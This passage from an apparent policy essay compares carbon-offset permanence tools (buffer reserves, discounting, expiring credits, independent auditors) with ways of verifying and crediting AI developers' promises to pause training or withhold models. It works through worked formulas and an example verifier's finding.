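The estimate depends just as much on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. In the main example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe and a pause has a 10% chance. In the scenario that supplied Gan's other inputs, the chances are 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. At those odds, the leader would at first rather stay paused than answer a breach by racing, so its threat to restart would not deter a breach. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the pause is worth so little that the agreement barely lasts through its first few days.

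The model also assumes that being overtaken is a disaster in itself. In Gan's simulation, a leader that ignored a breach from the first day and waited out all 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses top experts. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive. Gan's assumption makes sense if a country could use a temporary lead, for instance to gain a military advantage.

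I therefore trust the direction of the result much more than the date. In every variant that starts with some time to respond, less of it remains at month 24. This happens because compute grows, so an agreement that also froze each side's stock of chips should stop the decline. Inspectors who track chips from the factory could also check the freeze.

The decline hardly affects Anthropic's six-week delay, which is far shorter than any plausible response window, so the length of that delay will depend on the company's own decisions. It matters much more for the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, since the agreement in Gan's main example fails before a third of those five years have passed.

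### A forest that gets drier every year

Carbon stored in a forest can also become less secure while the forest looks the same. Suppose a forest has a 1% chance of burning down this year. The chance of losing it within 25 years is 22% if the risk stays constant, but 34% if the risk grows by 4% a year as the climate warms. A reserve based on this year's risk would therefore be too small, and California made this mistake.

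A fixed monitoring budget has the same flaw. If the two countries kept monitoring at the level that was just enough to deter cheating on the first day, the chance of exposing a breach in time would fall from 32% to 17% by month 24. A country could then expect to gain by cheating.

A clean record is less reassuring for a pause than for a forest, though. A rival that has kept a pause for 18 months because it had nothing to gain by cheating may break it in month 19 if that changes.

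## Crediting a commitment: discounts, reserves and expiry dates

A regulator or rival state often has to decide what to give in return for a commitment before knowing how long the commitment will last. Carbon programs face the same problem when they issue credits for a forest that may burn. They have tried several solutions, but the most common one is among the least suitable for AI.

### Shared reserves and leaked weights

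The most common remedy is a shared reserve of credits, like California's. *Buffer Pools & Beyond* (Gupton, Kuebbing and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that programs set aside 10 to 20% of the credits from projects such as forests. All seven large programs it examines have a reserve.

A reserve works well when losses are small, numerous and independent. Suppose 1,000 equal forest projects each have a 1% chance of burning this year. About ten will burn, and a reserve of 2% of the credits will cover the losses more than 99% of the time. Now suppose ten AI developers each withhold a model, and each has a 1% chance that somebody steals the weights and publishes them. The chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and a 2% reserve would cover only a fifth of one commitment. Even a reserve of one full commitment wouldn't help, because withholding another model doesn't remove the copies of the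 leaked one.

AI failures may also happen close together. A flaw in widely used server software could expose several developers' weights in the same week, and one company's withdrawal from a pause could prompt others to withdraw.

FAO's *Options for addressing the risk of non-permanence for land-based mitigation in carbon* (2024), a review from the United Nations' food agency, explains why deliberate reversals are effectively uninsurable. If a reserve covered them, a landowner could clear a forest, keep the profit and leave the reserve to cover the loss. Most programs therefore use the reserve mainly for events such as wildfires, and make landowners replace the credits after a deliberate reversal. A developer that releases a withheld model or secretly restarts training also reverses its commitment deliberately, so a shared reserve shouldn't cover the loss in that case either.

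A developer could instead deposit money that it would lose if it broke its promise. This would discourage deliberate breaches, and the money could pay for repairs after a theft, such as fixing the software flaws that a stolen hacking model can exploit. Gupton and colleagues describe a type of insurance that pays out at the first warning sign, such as falling rainfall, so the owner can act before the loss. They know of nobody selling it in carbon markets yet. An AI version could pay for emergency repairs as soon as a developer detected a theft, but it would only limit the harm.

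### What a temporary effect is worth

A program can also give less credit upfront. Groom and Venmans (2023), in *The social value of offsets*, ask how many tons a forest has to store temporarily to do as much good as one ton removed forever.

A forest that stores a ton of carbon dioxide for 50 years and then releases it has delayed an emission. The world is slightly cooler in the meantime, which prevents some damage. The value of the delay is the value of a permanent removal today minus the present value of the damage caused by the release.

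An earlier draft by Groom and Venmans (2022) gives a formula for this. Let $r$ be the annual rate at which economists discount future costs, and $x$ the rate at which the damage from emitting a ton grows. Let $\varphi$ be the annual risk that the forest fails or stops being additional, and $T$ the length of the contract in years. If the project starts now and these rates are constant, then

$$\frac{\text{value of temporary storage}}{\text{value of permanent storage}} = \frac{r-x}{r-x+\varphi}\Bigl(1-e^{-(r-x+\varphi)T}\Bigr)$$

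Groom and Venmans use a discount rate of 3.2%. If the damage grows by 2% a year, 50 years of riskless storage is worth about 45% of permanent storage. An annual risk of 0.5% reduces this to 40%, so a buyer would need 2.5 such offsets for each ton it emits. Their published paper gives a range of two to three. After 50 years the seller has met its obligation and can sell credits for the same forest again if it can show that the forest is still additional.

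Critics reject the exchange of temporary storage for permanent cuts. In *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions*, Brander and Broekhoff (2023) accept that temporary storage can buy time, but argue that it isn't equivalent to a permanent cut, because long-term warming depends mainly on total emissions and a ton emitted later adds as much to the total as a ton emitted now. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch adds in *Mortgaging the atmosphere* (2023) that the Paris Agreement set a physical limit on warming, which can't be met just by showing that benefits exceed costs. The two sides are pursuing different goals. Delay has value in itself if the aim is to reduce damage, but staying below a fixed temperature requires something permanent to follow.

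The value of delaying an AI capability also depends on the goal. Withholding a hacking tool for three months is worth a lot if software companies use the time to fix flaws in their products, because that prevents some attacks. Otherwise, the same attacks will just start three months later. A verifier should therefore ask what other people will do with the time. The ratio of 2.5 doesn't carry over to AI, because it comes from discounting over decades, and discounting makes little difference over 12 months.

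### Why a discount can drive out the honest sellers

Some carbon programs issue credits for less than the reduction they measured. If the deduction is right on average, the errors cancel out over thousands of projects. A regulator dealing with one AI developer cannot average out its errors this way. Even if it is 80% confident that the developer is complying, the model may not be withheld at all.

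A flat discount can also make adverse selection worse. Suppose regulatory relief is worth $40 million to each of two developers. One gives up nothing by withholding its model, and the other gives up $30 million in profit. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it halves the relief to $20 million. The first developer still gains, but the second would now lose $10 million and drops out. The regulator then gives relief only to the developer that gives up nothing in return. A discount is useful only if it depends on evidence about the particular developer.

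### Crediting on a pessimistic forecast

In *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits*, Balmford, Keshav and colleagues (2023) treat permanence as additionality over time. They keep comparing a project with similar land outside it, even after issuing credits. If the project later loses carbon faster than that land, it is losing the additionality it gained earlier.

Suppose a project and its comparison land each start with 100 tons of carbon:

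1. In the first decade, the comparison land loses 50 tons and the project loses none. The project earns 50 credits.
2. The evaluators make a deliberately pessimistic forecast. They assume that in the second decade the project will lose 75 tons while the comparison land loses its last 50. Half of the credited benefit would then disappear, and they expect the other half to disappear within five years after the project ends. They value the credits accordingly.
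3. Ten years later they check. If the project has still lost nothing, it has saved another 50 tons. It also gets back the 25 tons that the evaluators had wrongly expected it to lose, so it earns 75 new credits.
4. If the project has done worse than forecast, the evaluators deduct the difference from its later credits. In extreme cases they draw on a shared reserve.

For three example projects, Balmford and colleagues estimated that the first credits were worth 26 to 39% of permanent ones, so a buyer would need about 2.6 to 3.8 credits per ton. The method also rewards an owner for continuing to protect trees that have already earned credits, which the usual reserve does not.

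A verifier could assume at first that a rival will soon offer the same capability, and give more credit for each month in which none does. This suits AI commitments because rivals' launches are hard to predict but easy to observe. The developer would also have a reason to keep admitting inspectors. Deductions are less reliable, since they only deter a developer that wants future credit.

### Credits that expire

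The Clean Development Mechanism issued forestry credits with an expiry date. The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative quotes the rule that a temporary credit expired at the end of the commitment period following the one of its issue. The buyer then had to replace it. FAO reports that few countries wanted such credits, and that companies had little reason to buy them because the European Union's carbon market didn't accept them. This commercial failure doesn't show that expiring credits protected the climate badly.

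A 2024 European Union regulation has revived the idea of expiring credits. Credits for carbon stored temporarily in farmland, forests or products will expire when the monitoring period ends, unless continued monitoring proves the carbon is still there. ICVCM, a council that sets quality rules for voluntary credits, similarly treats an end to monitoring as a reversal the seller could have avoided. It wants programs to stop issuing credits until the seller has made up for such reversals. By contrast, according to FAO, Verra waits until a project has gone 15 years without a verification report before treating its credits as reversed.

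Expiry suits AI better than a reserve because the credit ends when the evidence does, and nobody has to replace what was lost. It also shortens the period the verifier has to forecast. If a pause clause has a 66% chance of surviving a year, as the record of Anthropic's clause suggested, it has a 90% chance of surviving three months at the same constant risk. At each renewal, the verifier of a pause would count the chips again, and the verifier of an unlearned model would repeat the recovery test at current prices. For a deletion, the verifier would check that the developer had not trained a replacement.

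Expiry limits how long other people rely on a promise that no longer holds, though it can't undo the harm from a leak. It works only if whatever the developer receives in return can expire too. A regulator can restore a safety test for the next model, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Short terms also create an opportunity to cheat. Gupton and colleagues describe a landowner who plans to cut timber later and sells short-term storage credits until then. A developer planning to launch a model in four months could likewise sell three one-month promises to withhold it first. Each renewal therefore has to retest the baseline as well as check compliance.

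### Who appoints the verifier, and what the developer may claim

The European Union's regulation also takes the choice of auditor away from the seller. The organization that certifies the project appoints the auditor, who must be legally and financially independent of the seller. National governments supervise the auditors, who must reassess each project at least every five years. However, the seller still applies to a certifying organization, which can charge fees. If these organizations compete for customers, the pressure to be lenient may move from the auditors to them.

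Joint Implementation showed that preventing sellers from choosing their own verifiers isn't enough if whoever chooses instead also benefits from approval. For AI, a regulator could charge all large developers a fee and assign verifiers by lot. The law would also have to guarantee the verifiers' access. If rival states agreed to a pause, each could send its own inspectors to the other, and they would have little reason to be lenient.

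A buyer of carbon credits can also claim a contribution instead of an offset. It says that it helped pay to protect a forest, but doesn't subtract the forest's carbon from its own emissions. A developer could likewise publish evidence that it withheld a model without asking for anything in return. This should be the default when nobody can show that a commitment is additional, because no regulator relaxes its rules in exchange. The drawback is that a developer that makes a real sacrifice gets only good publicity for it.

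### A 12-month promise worth 2.4 months

Suppose a developer promises to withhold a finished model for 12 months. Without the promise, it would have launched the model after four months, and a rival will offer the same capability after seven. The promise therefore delays the capability's release by three months. The verifier is 80% confident that the developer is complying, so the expected credit is 2.4 months, or 20% of the 12 months claimed.

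In general, if $a$ is the month of the planned launch, $b$ the month of the rival's launch, $T$ the length of the promise and $p$ the chance of compliance, then

$$\text{expected credit} = p \times \max\bigl(0,\ \min(b,T)-a\bigr)$$

This treats a broken promise as worth nothing. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Additional months | Expected credit (months) | Share of the claim |
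|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.4 | 20% |
| Promise lasts 24 months | 3 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Promise lasts 6 months | 2 | 1.6 | 27% |
| Developer would have launched after 1 month | 6 | 4.8 | 40% |
| Developer would have launched after 6 months | 1 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Rival launches after 5 months | 1 | 0.8 | 7% |
| No rival launches within the year | 8 | 6.4 | 53% |
| Verifier is 50% confident | 3 | 1.5 | 12.5% |
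| Verifier is certain | 3 | 3.0 | 25% |

The rival's launch date matters most here. Changing it can raise the credit from zero to 6.4 months, while perfect verification would add only 0.6 months. Doubling the length of the promise adds nothing, because the rival has already supplied the capability by then. The developer's own launch date matters almost as much, and a one-month error in either date changes the credit by a third. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore not spend all of it on checking compliance.

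When the dates are uncertain, the verifier should calculate the credit for each possible date and then average the credits, because using the average date can give the wrong result. If the rival is equally likely to launch after three months or 11, the average is still seven. But the credit is zero in the first case and 5.6 months in the second, which averages 2.8.

The timing of the credit matters too. A regulator that suspended a safety test for the whole 12 months would get nothing in return for nine of those months. An expiring credit would start at month four and end when the rival launched. If the verifier began with a pessimistic forecast that the rival would launch after five months, the verifier would credit 0.8 months at first and the other 1.6 as the next two months passed.

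### What the written finding should contain

A verifier's finding should show readers how the verifier reached the result and when to stop relying on it. For the same example, the finding might contain the following entries.

| Part of the finding | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody outside the company can use the named model for 12 months; dated text attached |
| Evidence | Access logs, tests of the products on sale, staff interviews |
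| Gaps | No access to one contractor's machines |
| Baseline | Launch after 3 to 6 months, most likely 4, judging by chips reserved before the promise |
| Leakage | Rival launches after 6 to 9 months, most likely 7 |
| Compliance | 65 to 90% confidence, best estimate 80% |
| Credit | 0 to 5.4 months, best estimate 2.4 |
| Possible reversal | Theft of the weights, which nobody could make good |
| Expiry | 90 days after the planned launch date, or earlier if a rival launches, the promise changes or inspectors lose access |
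| Permitted use | Regulator may postpone a test, but not cancel it |
| Independence | Regulator chose and paid the verifier; list of anything the developer redacted |

Critics can fairly object that such numbers make guesses look like measurements. In carbon markets, Gupton and colleagues report that rating agencies have disagreed about the same project, and Groom and Venmans found that earlier methods valued 50 years of storage at anything from 0 to 90% of permanent storage. In Groom and Venmans's own draft, a company that emitted a ton now and promised to remove it in 50 years would pay 40% of the carbon price for the delay. The University of Exeter's summary of the published paper, *Researchers calculate economic value of temporary carbon reduction* (2023), gives the figure as 33%. The 80% confidence in the example is even less secure, because there is no long record of similar AI commitments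 to compare it with.

A single score can also hide what kind of doubt the verifier has. A verifier who is 80% confident that a commitment caused three additional months of delay would give it a credit of 2.4 months, the same as for 12 additional months at 20% confidence.

Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the guesses, though. A regulator that praises a developer's "meaningful restraint" is also assuming something about when the model would have launched, but without stating it, so nobody can check it. The ranges are more useful than the score. In this example the credit could be zero, so the regulator should give the developer only benefits that it can later withdraw.
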